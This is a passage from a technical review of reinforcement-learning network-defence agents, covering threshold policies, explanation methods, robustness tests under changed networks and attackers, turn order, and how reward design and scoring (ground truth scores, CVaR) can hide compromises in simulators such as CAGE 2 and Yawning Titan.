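because the belief rises slightly in the meantime. Waiting is better only while b is below about 11%. That makes 11% the optimal threshold, and the drift described earlier takes the belief past it after 12 steps, or six minutes. The defender then acts in every episode, and in about 89% of them no intrusion has begun. This policy is optimal and completely readable. The fault, if it is one, lies in the rewards and in the assumed rate of attack. Informative alerts can only raise the threshold, since waiting then also brings evidence.

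The belief is also only as accurate as the estimated distributions used to compute it. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) added a stealthy exploit to CAGE 2. The simulator detects it only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. If there were no false alarms, a defender that expected the ordinary exploit would treat a step without an alert as evidence of 20 to 1 against an exploit, when the correct figure for the stealthy version is 10 to 9. It would therefore keep waiting even if its thresholds were perfect.

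Hammar and Stadler's three policies have a related weakness in that each was fitted to one attacker. On a live network, the defender does not know in advance whether it will face a novice or an expert. A defender fitted to the novice expects a burst of alerts, so the expert's quiet steps would lower its belief that an intrusion is under way. Its only stop would be to revoke certificates, which does not end the expert's intrusion.

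The defender also has to take its actions in a fixed order, so it can't skip one that may achieve little, such as revoking certificates when an intruder has come in through a software flaw and stolen no accounts. Hammar and Stadler name the fixed attackers and the fixed order of actions as the assumptions that limit practical use.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Hammar relaxes several of these assumptions in the thesis, and the policies become harder to read as a result.

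Hammar turns the model into a game to allow for an attacker that adapts. The attacker chooses when to start the intrusion and when to break it off, and Hammar assumes that the attacker knows the defender's belief. The defender has seven stops, including four new ones that drop traffic according to the priority of the alerts it causes. Under conditions similar to the earlier ones, each side's best response is again a threshold policy. The attacker starts when the defender's belief is low and breaks off when it is high.

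The training method is fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly learns the best response to a mixture of the other side's past policies. Over 500 rounds the learned defender improved, while the fixed policies did worse as the attacker adapted. The defender's prospects were poorest when its belief that an intrusion was under way was about 25%. Hammar's explanation is that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but not when the defender is so suspicious that it uses up its stops before the attack. An examiner can therefore check how the defender behaves near that level of belief.

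The resulting defender is a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. After 500 rounds with seven thresholds each, it can contain 3,500 thresholds. Each policy is still readable, but predicting the mixture's behaviour takes calculation. The attacker's choices are also limited to timing, since it draws its exploits at random once the intrusion has begun.

In another chapter, the defender chooses what to do as well as when. On an emulated network of 64 servers, it can move a server to another zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down or reset its accounts. Hammar proves that the problem splits into a separate game for each server. Each server can be unknown to the attacker, discovered or compromised, so the defender's belief about it now consists of three probabilities that sum to 1 and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. A curve across the triangle replaces the threshold,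 with waiting on one side and acting on the other. The curve determines only when to act, and a separate part of the policy selects the action.

The split assumes that each server's state depends only on its own previous state and the actions taken on it. The attack Du and Kiekintveld describe does not fit this assumption easily, because the attacker used a password found on the time server to get into the database server.

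Another chapter addresses wrong models of the game. Both sides start with conjectures and revise them by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Hammar proves that the conjectures converge to the best fit among the models under consideration. If none of those models is correct, the best fit will also be wrong, and it may be wrong about the unusual cases in particular.

For safety reasons, Hammar did not test the policies from the first two of these extensions on the target infrastructure, so the evidence for them comes from the simulator and the emulator.

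### Behaviour trees and decision trees

Thresholds suit a defender with one belief and a fixed list of actions. A CAGE 2 defender must also choose which action to take and on which machine, so a readable policy for it needs a different form.

A behaviour tree breaks a task into a hierarchy of conditions and subtasks. Potteiger and colleagues cite two earlier CAGE 2 defenders, from 2024 and 2025, that use these trees to switch between learned policies as the attacker's behaviour changes. An examiner can read why the defender switched, but each action still comes from a learned policy. Switching to the wrong policy can badly weaken the defence. Foley and colleagues' B-line specialist, for example, scored poorly against Meander.

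The 2026 work instead uses the tree to reward the attacker during training for each stage of progress, which helps it discover how to use new actions such as the stealthy exploit and denial-of-service attacks. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained two defenders against the resulting attackers. The defenders' rewards improved significantly, and they remained robust against B-line and Meander, but they are no easier to read. The result also points to a risk for the switching design. If its tree only distinguishes B-line from Meander, it has no suitable branch for an attacker that behaves like neither.

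A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To distil one from a neural network, a researcher records the network's observations and actions over many episodes, then fits a tree that reproduces those actions. Size is a problem because a tree that can select any of the 145 actions in CAGE 2 needs at least 145 end points, and more if the same action is right in several situations.

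Rare cases are a harder problem. If a situation lasts one step and occurs once in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, a recording of 10,000 episodes contains about 10 examples among a million steps. A tree can get all 10 wrong and still agree with the network 99.999% of the time. An examiner who uses the tree only to explain the network would then be misled about the cases that matter most. Replacing the network with the tree avoids this, because the examiner then reads the rule that will run. Running both on the same episodes would show any loss of average performance.

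## Explaining CAGE 2 defenders and testing them under changed conditions

The leading CAGE 2 defenders are neural networks that nobody has replaced with a readable rule, so researchers have tried to work out which inputs drive their actions. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt, begins with the attackers. Its baseline is the group's own defender, which won the first CAGE challenge.

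### Recognising an attacker by its fourth step

The researchers graphed each action taken by the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, along with whether it succeeded and how it changed the network. B-line starts by picking one machine and pursuing it, while Meander scans several first. Either attacker needs at least three actions to gain user access to a machine, so the defender can see the first unambiguous sign of an attack at the fourth step.

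This suggested a simple rule for a controller. If two different machines have been scanned within four steps, the attacker is Meander; otherwise it is B-line, or there is no attacker. The controller applies the rule once per episode and hands over to a specialist defender trained against that attacker. Foley and colleagues also built a learned controller. For every pattern of four observations it has seen, it keeps a running score for each of three guesses, which are Meander, B-line and no attacker. A correct guess earns +1 and a wrong one -1.

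Both controllers identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. At the same point, the baseline's controller recognised B-line 77% of the time and never recognised Meander. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller and specialists | -18.5 (34.4) | -47.6 (88.2) |
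| Baseline controller, new specialists | -13.1 (6.5) | -21.2 (6.1) |
| Learned controller, new specialists | -13.0 (6.3) | -17.6 (4.5) |

Most of the improvement came from the specialists. The new controller added a few points against Meander and almost nothing against B-line.

For rare cases, the standard deviations are more informative than the averages. Foley and colleagues tested two B-line specialists, one that reads 53 bits and one that reads a summary of 27 numbers. With the simple rule as controller, their averages against B-line were -14.1 and -13.1, but their standard deviations were 27.7 and 6.1. A single episode scoring about -870 among the 1,000 would be enough to explain the wider spread and most of the gap in the averages.

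### An attacker of neither kind

The controller has to assign every attacker to one of the categories it was built for, and a wrong choice can greatly reduce the defender's score. The 27-number B-line specialist averaged -13 against B-line but -270 against Meander. The Meander specialist's scores differed much less, averaging -18 against Meander and -25 against B-line. Mistaking B-line for Meander would lower the score by about 12 points per episode, and the opposite mistake would lower it by about 250.

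The simple rule errs in the more harmful direction. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and scans nothing for four steps, the rule does not classify it as Meander and so selects the B-line specialist. That specialist performs very badly if the intruder then works through each subnet as Meander does.

The learned controller doesn't handle unfamiliar patterns well either. For a new pattern, all three guesses start with a score of zero, so its first choice is arbitrary. Foley and colleagues suggest that it could learn to recognise new behaviour while running. But it learns from feedback on whether its guesses were correct, which nobody could provide during a live intrusion, and its list of guesses would still not include a new attacker.

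Attackers can also change their behaviour during an episode. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) uses an attacker that begins as Meander and switches to B-line at a random time, because an intruder may explore before attacking. A controller that chooses a specialist only once per episode would miss the switch. This would probably do little harm, since the Meander specialist copes with B-line, but the controller could fail badly if the attacker switched from B-line to Meander.

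*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) proposes a monitor that checks at every time step for departures from the defender's expected behaviour, so that human experts can deal with them. This would give the defender an alternative to picking the nearest specialist. However, the monitor can't help at the fourth step if the new attacker has so far behaved exactly like B-line.

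### Withholding inputs and ranking them

To explain the specialists, Foley and colleagues first ran an ablation study, which withholds one kind of input and measures how far the return falls. They withheld the defender's information about the attacker's access to each machine, then its information about scans, then whether its previous action had succeeded.

The Meander specialist's average fell from -18 to -781 without the access information, and to -45 without the scan information. It does not use the third input, but removing that input lowered the two B-line specialists' averages to -30 and -41, two to three times worse than normal. The average of the specialist that takes 27 numbers as input fell most without the scan information.

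The score of -781 is worse than random play. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the organisers' baseline results, in which a defender choosing actions at random averages -566 against Meander and one that does nothing averages -972. The score is probably this low because blanked-out access bits still carry a meaning. If the ablation sets them to zero, they indicate that the attacker has no access anywhere, so the policy loses correct information and receives false information in its place. An ablation therefore measures both the value of an input and how the policy behaves in a situation it never met in training.

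Foley and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that divides credit for an output among the inputs. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes input i, and v(S) is the policy's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The formula gives the average change in this output when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

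In an invented example, the probability of a restore is 2% with nothing known, 50% with only the access information, 10% with only the scan information and 70% with both. Revealing the access information adds 48 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 54. The scan information adds 8 or 20, so its share is 14. The shares sum to 68 points, the full rise from 2% to 70%.

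Access information ranked as the most important input for all three specialists, followed by scan information. Whether the previous action succeeded ranked last for the two specialists that use this input.

### The limits of a ranking

This result rules out some faults, such as having memorised a timetable of actions, because a defender that had done so would not depend so heavily on where the attacker is. But the ranking shows only that the policy responds to access information, and the response could still be a poor one. Foley and colleagues go further than the ranking supports when they conclude that their defenders are aware of the need to remove attackers.

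*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* compares the actions of two leading CAGE 2 entries, one of them from Foley's group, with the true state of the network. When the attacker broke into an enterprise server, the defenders restored it immediately. About 65–70% of restores were on machines where the attacker had only user access, so a Remove would have worked without the penalty for restoring. This may be wasteful or a sensible precaution, since one in every four or five successful exploits gave privileged access at once, and Remove fails in that case. A defender could rank access information first under either explanation.

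The other entry, Cardiff's competition winner, had a clearer fault. About 56% of its actions were Removes, but only 0.26% were Removes on a machine where the attacker had user access. Its most common action therefore almost never had any effect, and this was not visible in the score because a Remove carries no penalty.

A ranking also reflects only the observations used to compute it. If none of them shows root access on all three enterprise servers at once, the ranking contains no information about what the policy does in that case. An input that never varies in the sample is assigned no importance, even if changing it would drastically alter the policy's behaviour.

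The samples used to explain a defender can be small. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) explains a defender for vehicle networks using 80 test cases. Across these cases, SHAP values rose smoothly with the strength of the defender's beliefs, which the paper presents as evidence that the policy does not switch abruptly at a threshold. This evidence covers only conditions like those in the sample, and a situation that occurs in one state out of 1,000 has a 92% chance of being absent from 80 randomly chosen cases.

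Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), who study learned attackers in *Unveiling the Black Box*, add two objections to methods like SHAP. These methods explain one decision at a time and ignore the order of events, and other researchers have shown that such explanations can be manipulated to mislead. The first objection matters for any defender with a memory, because the cause of an action may have occurred many steps earlier.

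### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the decision. *DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) tests this by removing the parts of the input that the explanation picks out. If those parts mattered, the model's confidence in its prediction should drop.

Their defender reads a graph of processes, files and network connections, with links showing which caused which. It estimates the stage of the attack from this graph and then chooses a response. The explanation marks the parts of the graph, the time steps and the features behind the result. Phan and Bauschert also make explanation part of training, through this objective:

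J = J_RL − 0.1 × L_align + 0.05 × Conf

J_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. L_align is a penalty that grows when the features driving the policy differ from those in the explanation. Conf is a confidence score for the explanation.

On a test network under automated attack, this defender's explanations scored 0.79 for fidelity, compared with 0.62 for an earlier version whose explanations were added only after training. The defender also stopped 89.6% of attacks before a critical stage, up from 84.7%.

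The fidelity result is useful evidence because the training objective does not directly reward performance on that test. The explanations' confidence also rose, from 0.71 to 0.86, but this is weaker evidence because training rewarded confidence. When Phan and Bauschert removed that reward, confidence fell to 0.74, while the accuracy measure fell only from 0.915 to 0.910.

Even the fidelity comparison has weaknesses. It involves two different policies, so the second may be easier to explain. Deleting parts of a graph can also produce an input unlike any in training, as in the ablation study. An average fidelity of 0.79 does not show whether the explanations are faithful for the 10% of attacks that got through, which an examiner would most want explained.

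A follow-up, *DeepFaith* (2026), describes DeepXplain's explanations as machine-centric and not directly suited to communicating with analysts. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interpretability signals to help decide whether the defender may carry out an action, rather than using explanations only to justify actions afterwards.

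A decision tree copied from a policy may not represent it faithfully. Nyberg and colleagues made such a tree from a defender in their cyber range trial. The defender's policy treats machines according to their type and connections, so it can handle a network it has not seen. But the tree's inputs referred to particular machines, so the tree did not fully represent the policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) improves how examples are collected by adding situations that the tree itself reaches when it acts. This corrects mistakes that would otherwise build up, but situations that neither the policy nor the tree reaches still go unchecked.

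### Rearranged networks and a clumsier attacker

Testing a defender under changed conditions gives more direct evidence than an explanation. In 2022, Wolk and colleagues at Apple ran three such tests on their six CAGE 2 entries. In the first, they swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines and the order in which the attacker discovers them. In the second, they swapped two enterprise servers. In the third, they left the machines unchanged and added routes from the user machines to the servers.

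The table gives results for four of the entries. Each figure is the sum of six average returns, one for each combination of two attackers and three episode lengths.

| Defender and competition rank | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble (2nd) | -57 | -166 | -172 | -71 |
| Transfer Learning (8th) | -70 | -132 | -132 | -88 |
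| Tuned PPO (10th) | -73 | -95 | -166 | -74 |
| HPPO (14th) | -120 | -177 | -256 | -117 |

The defenders did badly on the swapped networks, even though these were no harder to defend than the originals. This was because each input bit belongs to a particular machine, so the defenders had learned facts about individual machines that were no longer true. They had also learned which decoys to plant on which machines, and a decoy made for one operating system is useless on another.

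Multi-Ensemble, which takes a vote among 37 models, lost most of its advantage. After the user machines were swapped, it scored far worse than Tuned PPO, a single model that had ranked eight places lower. Scores fell much less when routes were added, which Wolk and colleagues consider the most realistic of the three changes because an organisation usually knows its machines but may not know every path between them.

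Wolk and colleagues also altered the attacker. Meander normally avoids machines it has already exploited, even after the defender has cleared them. The new version, RandomMeander, may attack any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls. A defender that does nothing scores 18% better against it, yet five of the six learned defenders did worse. Multi-Ensemble fell from -19 to -27 and Tuned PPO from -23 to -38, apparently because RandomMeander returns to machines it has lost, behaviour the defenders had never seen. These drops are small in absolute terms, but RandomMeander was not designed to beat these defenders, and Wolk and colleagues suspect that more effective attackers remain untested. In later work, researchers search for such attackers by optimising them against a given defender.

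### Who moves first

In MiniCAGE, the fast rewrite of CAGE 2, the defender and attacker take turns, and the defender goes first. On a real network, either can act at any time. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of turn order in *SoK*. They trained defenders with the defender going first, the attacker going first, or a random order, then tested them under all three conditions.

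| Order in training | Tested with defender first | Tested with attacker first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender first | -17.2 | -72.7 | -45.5 |
| Attacker first | -21.0 | -15.8 | -18.3 |
| Random | -19.9 | -28.4 | -24.6 |

A defender trained in the standard order, in which it moves first, scored four times worse when the attacker moved first. Training with the attacker moving first produced a defender that lost only about five points when the order was switched. McFadden and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry. A defender used to moving first may learn to use Remove before the attacker can gain root. If the attacker gets an extra move, it would already have root, and Remove would fail.

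They also varied the attacker. Defenders trained only on B-line scored -19 against it and -104 against Meander. Training on a mixture reduced that imbalance, with scores of -40 against B-line and -79 against Meander. But defenders trained only on Meander scored -79 against B-line and -61 against Meander, so their worst score was no worse than the mixed group's. When tested on an even mixture of attackers, all three groups scored between -60 and -70, with overlapping confidence intervals.

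These results also make Foley and colleagues' findings less reassuring. Their Meander specialist coped well with B-line, but the MiniCAGE defenders trained on Meander did not. Whether a policy tolerates an unfamiliar attacker seems to depend on details of its training, so each defender needs its own test.

### The pitfalls behind unreliable results

The turn-order experiment illustrates one of 11 methodological pitfalls that McFadden and colleagues looked for in 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on deep reinforcement learning for security. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. Only seven concern autonomous cyber defence, so these figures describe reinforcement learning across security, including malware and software testing.

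Some pitfalls, such as leaving out the training settings, mainly make a result hard to reproduce. Six have a closer connection with rare cases:

| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present | Connection with rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence not demonstrated | 42.4% | 28.8% | The policy may still be unsettled in some situations |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 57.6% | 9.1% | Another run might fail where this one succeeded |
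| Hidden information not dealt with | 30.3% | 30.3% | Different situations look the same to the policy |
| Changing conditions not dealt with | 34.9% | 19.7% | New attackers and software fall outside training |
| Oversimplified test environment | 18.2% | 22.7% | The unusual situations may not exist in the test |
| Unrealistic deployment assumptions | 15.2% | 13.6% | A routine event can be new to the policy |

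A policy has converged when further training no longer changes its strategy much. McFadden and colleagues warn that unconverged policies behave unpredictably and that rare edge cases can make this worse. They recommend publishing the learning curve, which plots average reward during training. In their MiniCAGE runs, average reward had levelled off by 2.5 million steps in two of the four settings and was still improving in the other two.

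A flat curve is necessary evidence, but it is weak evidence about rare situations. A run of 2.5 million steps contains 25,000 episodes of 100 steps, so a situation that occurs once in 1,000 episodes comes up about 25 times. The policy's response to that situation might still be changing after the average has levelled off.

### Moving to another simulator or to real software

Researchers call the drop in performance from a simulator to a real network the sim-to-real gap. Hicks and colleagues divide it into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn network activity into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of the network would close only the virtualisation gap, so it would not fix the turn-order problem, which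 is part of the modelling gap.

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) examined what happens when the encoding changes. They studied attackers, but a defender moved to a new network would face the same difficulty. They trained a policy in Cyberwheel and ran it without retraining in two other simulators, NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim, using a hand-written translation to match observations and actions. In some runs, a neural network also adjusted the translated observations so that those from the two simulators had similar statistics.

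In NetSecGame, which resembles Cyberwheel, the policy won 13.5% of episodes without the translation and 47.4% with it. Adding the extra network made no real difference. In CyberBattleSim, which is much less like Cyberwheel, the policy won no episodes with the translation alone and all 20 with the extra network. In the failed runs, the observations had the right format but the numbers meant something different, and the policy did almost nothing. This failure could easily go unnoticed, because doing nothing is also the correct response when there is no intrusion.

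Saika and colleagues leave full tests on emulated machines to future work, but they compare their policies' mix of action types with that of a policy run on an emulator. The transferred policies match that mix more closely than the original policy does. This is weak evidence of success, because a policy can choose the right mix of actions and still aim them at the wrong machines.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that a small defender model trained to imitate a large language model transfers "reasonably" across CybORG networks of 4 to 12 machines. Hicks and colleagues mention a British government programme that had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a real system, after considerable engineering work.

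The cyber range trial by Nyberg and colleagues is the most detailed test of how well defenders transfer to real software. Removing up to three machines made no significant difference to any defender's performance, so describing machines by type appears to avoid the problem that Wolk and colleagues found. Adding ordinary users harmed performance much more. With users present, each kind of attack indicator gave a false alert on about 3.3% of time steps, while the best learned defender had trained with a rate of 1%. Against an attacker that took the direct route to its target, adding users raised this defender's total penalty by 80%, mostly through needless shutdowns and disconnections.

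Against the direct attacker with users present, doing nothing had the lowest cost, averaging 2,883, compared with 2,956 for the human operators and 5,812 for the best learned defender. Inaction did well because this attacker compromised few valuable machines and the cost function penalises downtime heavily. Against an attacker that explored more widely, the cost was 10,875 for inaction, 8,597 for the learned defender and 2,875 for the humans. The humans adapted to both attackers, while the learned defender overreacted to the direct attacker and did too little to stop the wider-ranging one.

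Some failures came from the connection between the policy and the network. The defender acted as if its commands always worked, but some never ran because a message queue was full. An early version of the command to isolate a machine also stopped that machine's alerts from reaching the defender. Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers disabled that ability.

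For several rounds, the attack software was faulty, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the mistake only when a defender that does nothing performed very well.

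## Compromises that the usual score does not record

A score can overstate how well a defender performs even when the attack software works, because simulators usually check the network only at the end of each time step. Bates and colleagues found that an attacker can compromise a machine and lose it again between two checks, so that neither the reward nor the defender's next observation records the compromise.

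### What happens within a time step

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* describes a Yawning Titan step in which the attacker acts, then the defender acts, and then the simulator returns the reward. Suppose an attacker that holds two machines takes a third, and the defender then restores one. A reward that subtracts 1 for each compromised machine is -2, the same as if neither side had acted.

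On a real network, an unrecorded compromise could matter a great deal, because restoring a server removes the intruder but doesn't take back the data or passwords the intruder has already copied.

Bates and colleagues therefore propose a *ground truth score* for each step t:

Score_GT(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

Here m_intra is the number of compromised machines after the first side has moved, and m_end is the number after both have moved. In the example, the score is max(3, 2) = 3. Lower scores are better. The score does not depend on the reward used in training, so researchers can use it to compare defenders trained on different rewards.

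One of their own results shows how many compromises a return can leave out. They trained some defenders on a reward of one point for every step that ends with no machine compromised. When the attacker moved first, these defenders earned the full 100 points in 100-step Yawning Titan episodes, but their ground truth score was 0.9 because the attacker held a machine at some point in nine steps out of ten.

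No defender could have done better in that setting, because the attacker strikes on 90% of steps and always succeeds, and the defender can only respond afterwards. But these defenders earned their perfect return in an odd way, by restoring a machine at every step. Since each step ended with a clean network, their observations never showed an intrusion, and they had learned to restore the attacker's entry point anyway. About ten of the 100 restores in each episode were on a machine that had not been attacked.

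The new score also misses some differences between defenders. A defender that evicts the intruder within every step gets max(1, 0) = 1, and one that leaves the intruder on the same machine for the whole episode gets max(1, 1) = 1. Reporting both counts would distinguish them. The score also weights every machine equally. Because it requires the true state of the network, Bates and colleagues intend it for training and evaluation rather than live use.

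If the defender moves first, the attacker's gains are still in place when the step ends, and the reward records them. The fault therefore comes from the turn order, unlike the penalties for actions that never run, which Rice and colleagues found in CAGE 4. Some newer simulators do not give the attacker and defender equal turns. In *NetForge RL* (2026), an exploit takes five or six clock ticks and isolating a machine takes one. A ground truth score there would need the maximum over every tick between consecutive defender decisions.

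### Five ways to reward a defender

The usual CAGE 2 reward is *dense*, which means it combines several penalties and gives feedback at almost every step. A *sparse* reward gives feedback only in one or two specified situations. Bates and colleagues compared five rewards.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
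| Sparse negative | -1 if every machine is compromised | -1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Plain dense | -1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
| Dense with action charges | As plain dense, minus 0.5 for a restore, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The Yawning Titan networks were lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines. Bates and colleagues used three orders of play: attacker first, defender first, and an order that flips from one step to the next, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. For each combination of reward, network and order, they trained 25 policies and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They used PPO for most runs and repeated the comparison with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action and picks the action with the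 highest value.

The next table gives the average ground truth score for PPO across all five network sizes, with decoys available.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Changing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Plain dense | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Dense with action charges | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |
| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

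The two rewards that give points for a clean network did best in every column. On the 50-machine line with the attacker moving first, all 25 training runs with each of them reached the best possible score, and no run with the other three rewards did.

The changing order was much harder for the defenders. On 50 machines, those trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 27 compromised machines and those trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 18, compared with 31 to 32 for the dense rewards. But the best run with either of the two successful sparse rewards averaged only 0.94. Training with the same reward could therefore produce an excellent defender or one that lost most of the network.

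### Why the dense rewards did worse

When the attacker moves first, restoring the entry point at every step is the ideal policy under both the plain dense reward and the sparse positive reward. It leaves nothing to penalise, so it earns the maximum reward in each case. The plain dense reward therefore set a suitable goal, but the defenders trained on it failed to learn how to reach it.

Bates and colleagues tested whether the reward's positive sign was responsible. On ten machines, they lowered the sparse positive reward by one, so that a clean network earned 0 and any compromise earned -1. With the changing order, the shifted reward scored 1.22, close to the original's 0.99. The plain dense reward scored 6.33, and a dense reward with positive numbers scored 6.80.

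Some of the gap may still come from the training software. While testing other shifts, Bates and colleagues found that standard PPO sets a single limit on the combined size of updates to the part of the network that predicts future reward and the part that chooses actions. Large prediction errors can therefore reduce how much the network learns about actions. They separated the two parts for that test. Dense rewards on a 50-machine line range from 0 to -50 per step, so training with them might have the same problem. Repeating the dense-reward runs with the modified software would help show how much of the result is due to sparsity.

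The evidence that sparse rewards make training steadier also needs care. Bates and colleagues measure the spread of the middle half of the changes in average return between successive evaluations. Averaged over all the Yawning Titan settings, this spread was more than 20 times larger for the dense rewards than for the sparse positive one. Chan, Fishman and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) and recommend dividing it by the range of performance, because variability tends to grow with the size of the scores. The formula that Bates and colleagues give omits this step, so the larger numbers in dense rewards may account for part of the difference.

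They also measured how much the 25 final policies differed, after subtracting a mean μ from each run's return and dividing by σ. If σ is the standard deviation across the runs, dividing by it removes the spread that the measure should capture, so a tight group of runs can get the same value as a scattered one.

### The worst 5% of episodes

An average can also hide a few very bad episodes. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst cases only. Chan and colleagues define it for a score X, where higher is better, as

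CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

VaR_α(X) is the score at or below which the worst fraction α of cases fall, and E is the average score over those cases. For counts of compromised machines, where higher is worse, the calculation uses the highest values instead.

Take two invented defenders, each tested for 100 episodes and scored by the average number of compromised machines per step.

| Defender | 95 ordinary episodes | 5 worst episodes | Average | CVaR at 5% |
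|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 each | 3.2 each | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| B | 1.0 each | 7.0 each | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The averages are equal, and B does better in 95 episodes out of 100, but in bad episodes it loses more than twice as many machines. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives bad episodes extra weight during CAGE 4 training because losing the whole critical zone once may outweigh many successes.

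In Yawning Titan, the worst 5% of episodes added little information. When the attacker moved first, the best defenders scored 0.90 on average and 0.96 in their worst episodes. Chance alone explains that difference, because the attacker strikes on about 96 steps instead of 90 in the unluckiest 5% of episodes.

An episode can go wrong in more ways in MiniCAGE, and the results there were less favourable to sparse rewards. The figures are for PPO, and the last two columns give averages per 100-step episode.

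| Reward | Compromised machines per step | Same, worst 5% | Disruptions of the operational server | Restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

The sparse positive defenders had slightly fewer compromises on average than those trained on the standard reward, but clearly more in the worst 5%. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often. This barely changes the ground truth score because the score counts that server as one machine among 13.

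The two groups defended different parts of the network. Sparse positive defenders made 63 of their 66 restores on user machines and mostly kept the attacker there. Defenders trained on the standard reward made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise servers, but the attacker still gained privileged access there about 22 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times for the sparse positive group. The standard reward encourages defenders to focus on servers by penalising a restore more heavily than an intrusion on a workstation.

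Bates and colleagues suggest that the extra disruptions may come from too little exploration in training, which better settings might fix. They also consider whether sacrificing the enterprise servers is the best way to protect the operational one, but call such a sacrifice untenable in practice. It might be acceptable to an organisation whose operational server runs a power station.

### What CVaR can say about rare cases

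CVaR is calculated only from the worst episodes in a test. In a test of 1,000 episodes, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of not appearing at all. If it appeared once and the attacker took all 13 machines instead of two, the CVaR for the worst 5%, or 50 episodes, would rise by only about 0.2 machines.

Averaging a smaller share of the worst episodes leaves fewer episodes to average. The worst 0.1% of 1,000 episodes is a single episode. To make up for this shortage, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a curve to all losses above a high threshold and use it to estimate more extreme ones. Policies they trained this way for financial hedging lost less in extreme market scenarios than policies trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate.

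The method assumes that extreme losses continue the pattern of moderately bad ones. That may be reasonable for market movements, but an intruder who stays inactive for fifty steps could defeat a defender in a way unlike any of its moderately bad episodes. CVaR also depends on the attacker used in the test, so a defender can do very well in its worst 5% of episodes against B-line and still fail against a different attacker.

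### Whether sparse rewards are safer

In a summary for the conference that accepted the paper, Bates and colleagues describe the simplest sparse rewards as consistently more effective and lower in risk. The Yawning Titan results largely support this, but the MiniCAGE results contradict the claim about risk. The paper itself limits the claim to rewards that match the defender's goal and that the defender encounters often enough during training.

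The sparse negative reward fails the second condition because the penalised disaster becomes rarer as the defender improves, which leaves the defender less to learn from. A reward for a clean network can fail in the same way. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and shorter study, tested Yawning Titan defenders that moved first and had no decoys. A step could then end with a clean network only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10% of the time. On ten machines, the sparse positive defenders averaged 3.91 compromises and the plain dense ones 1.76. On 50 machines, the figures were 12.68 and 8.30. Once the defenders could plant decoys to block attacks in advance, the sparse positive group had no compromises on networks of up to 20 machines.

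The choice of algorithm matters too. With DQN and the defender moving first, the average was below 0.8 under the plain dense reward, even with decoys available, compared with 2.12 under sparse positive and 1.25 under positive-negative.

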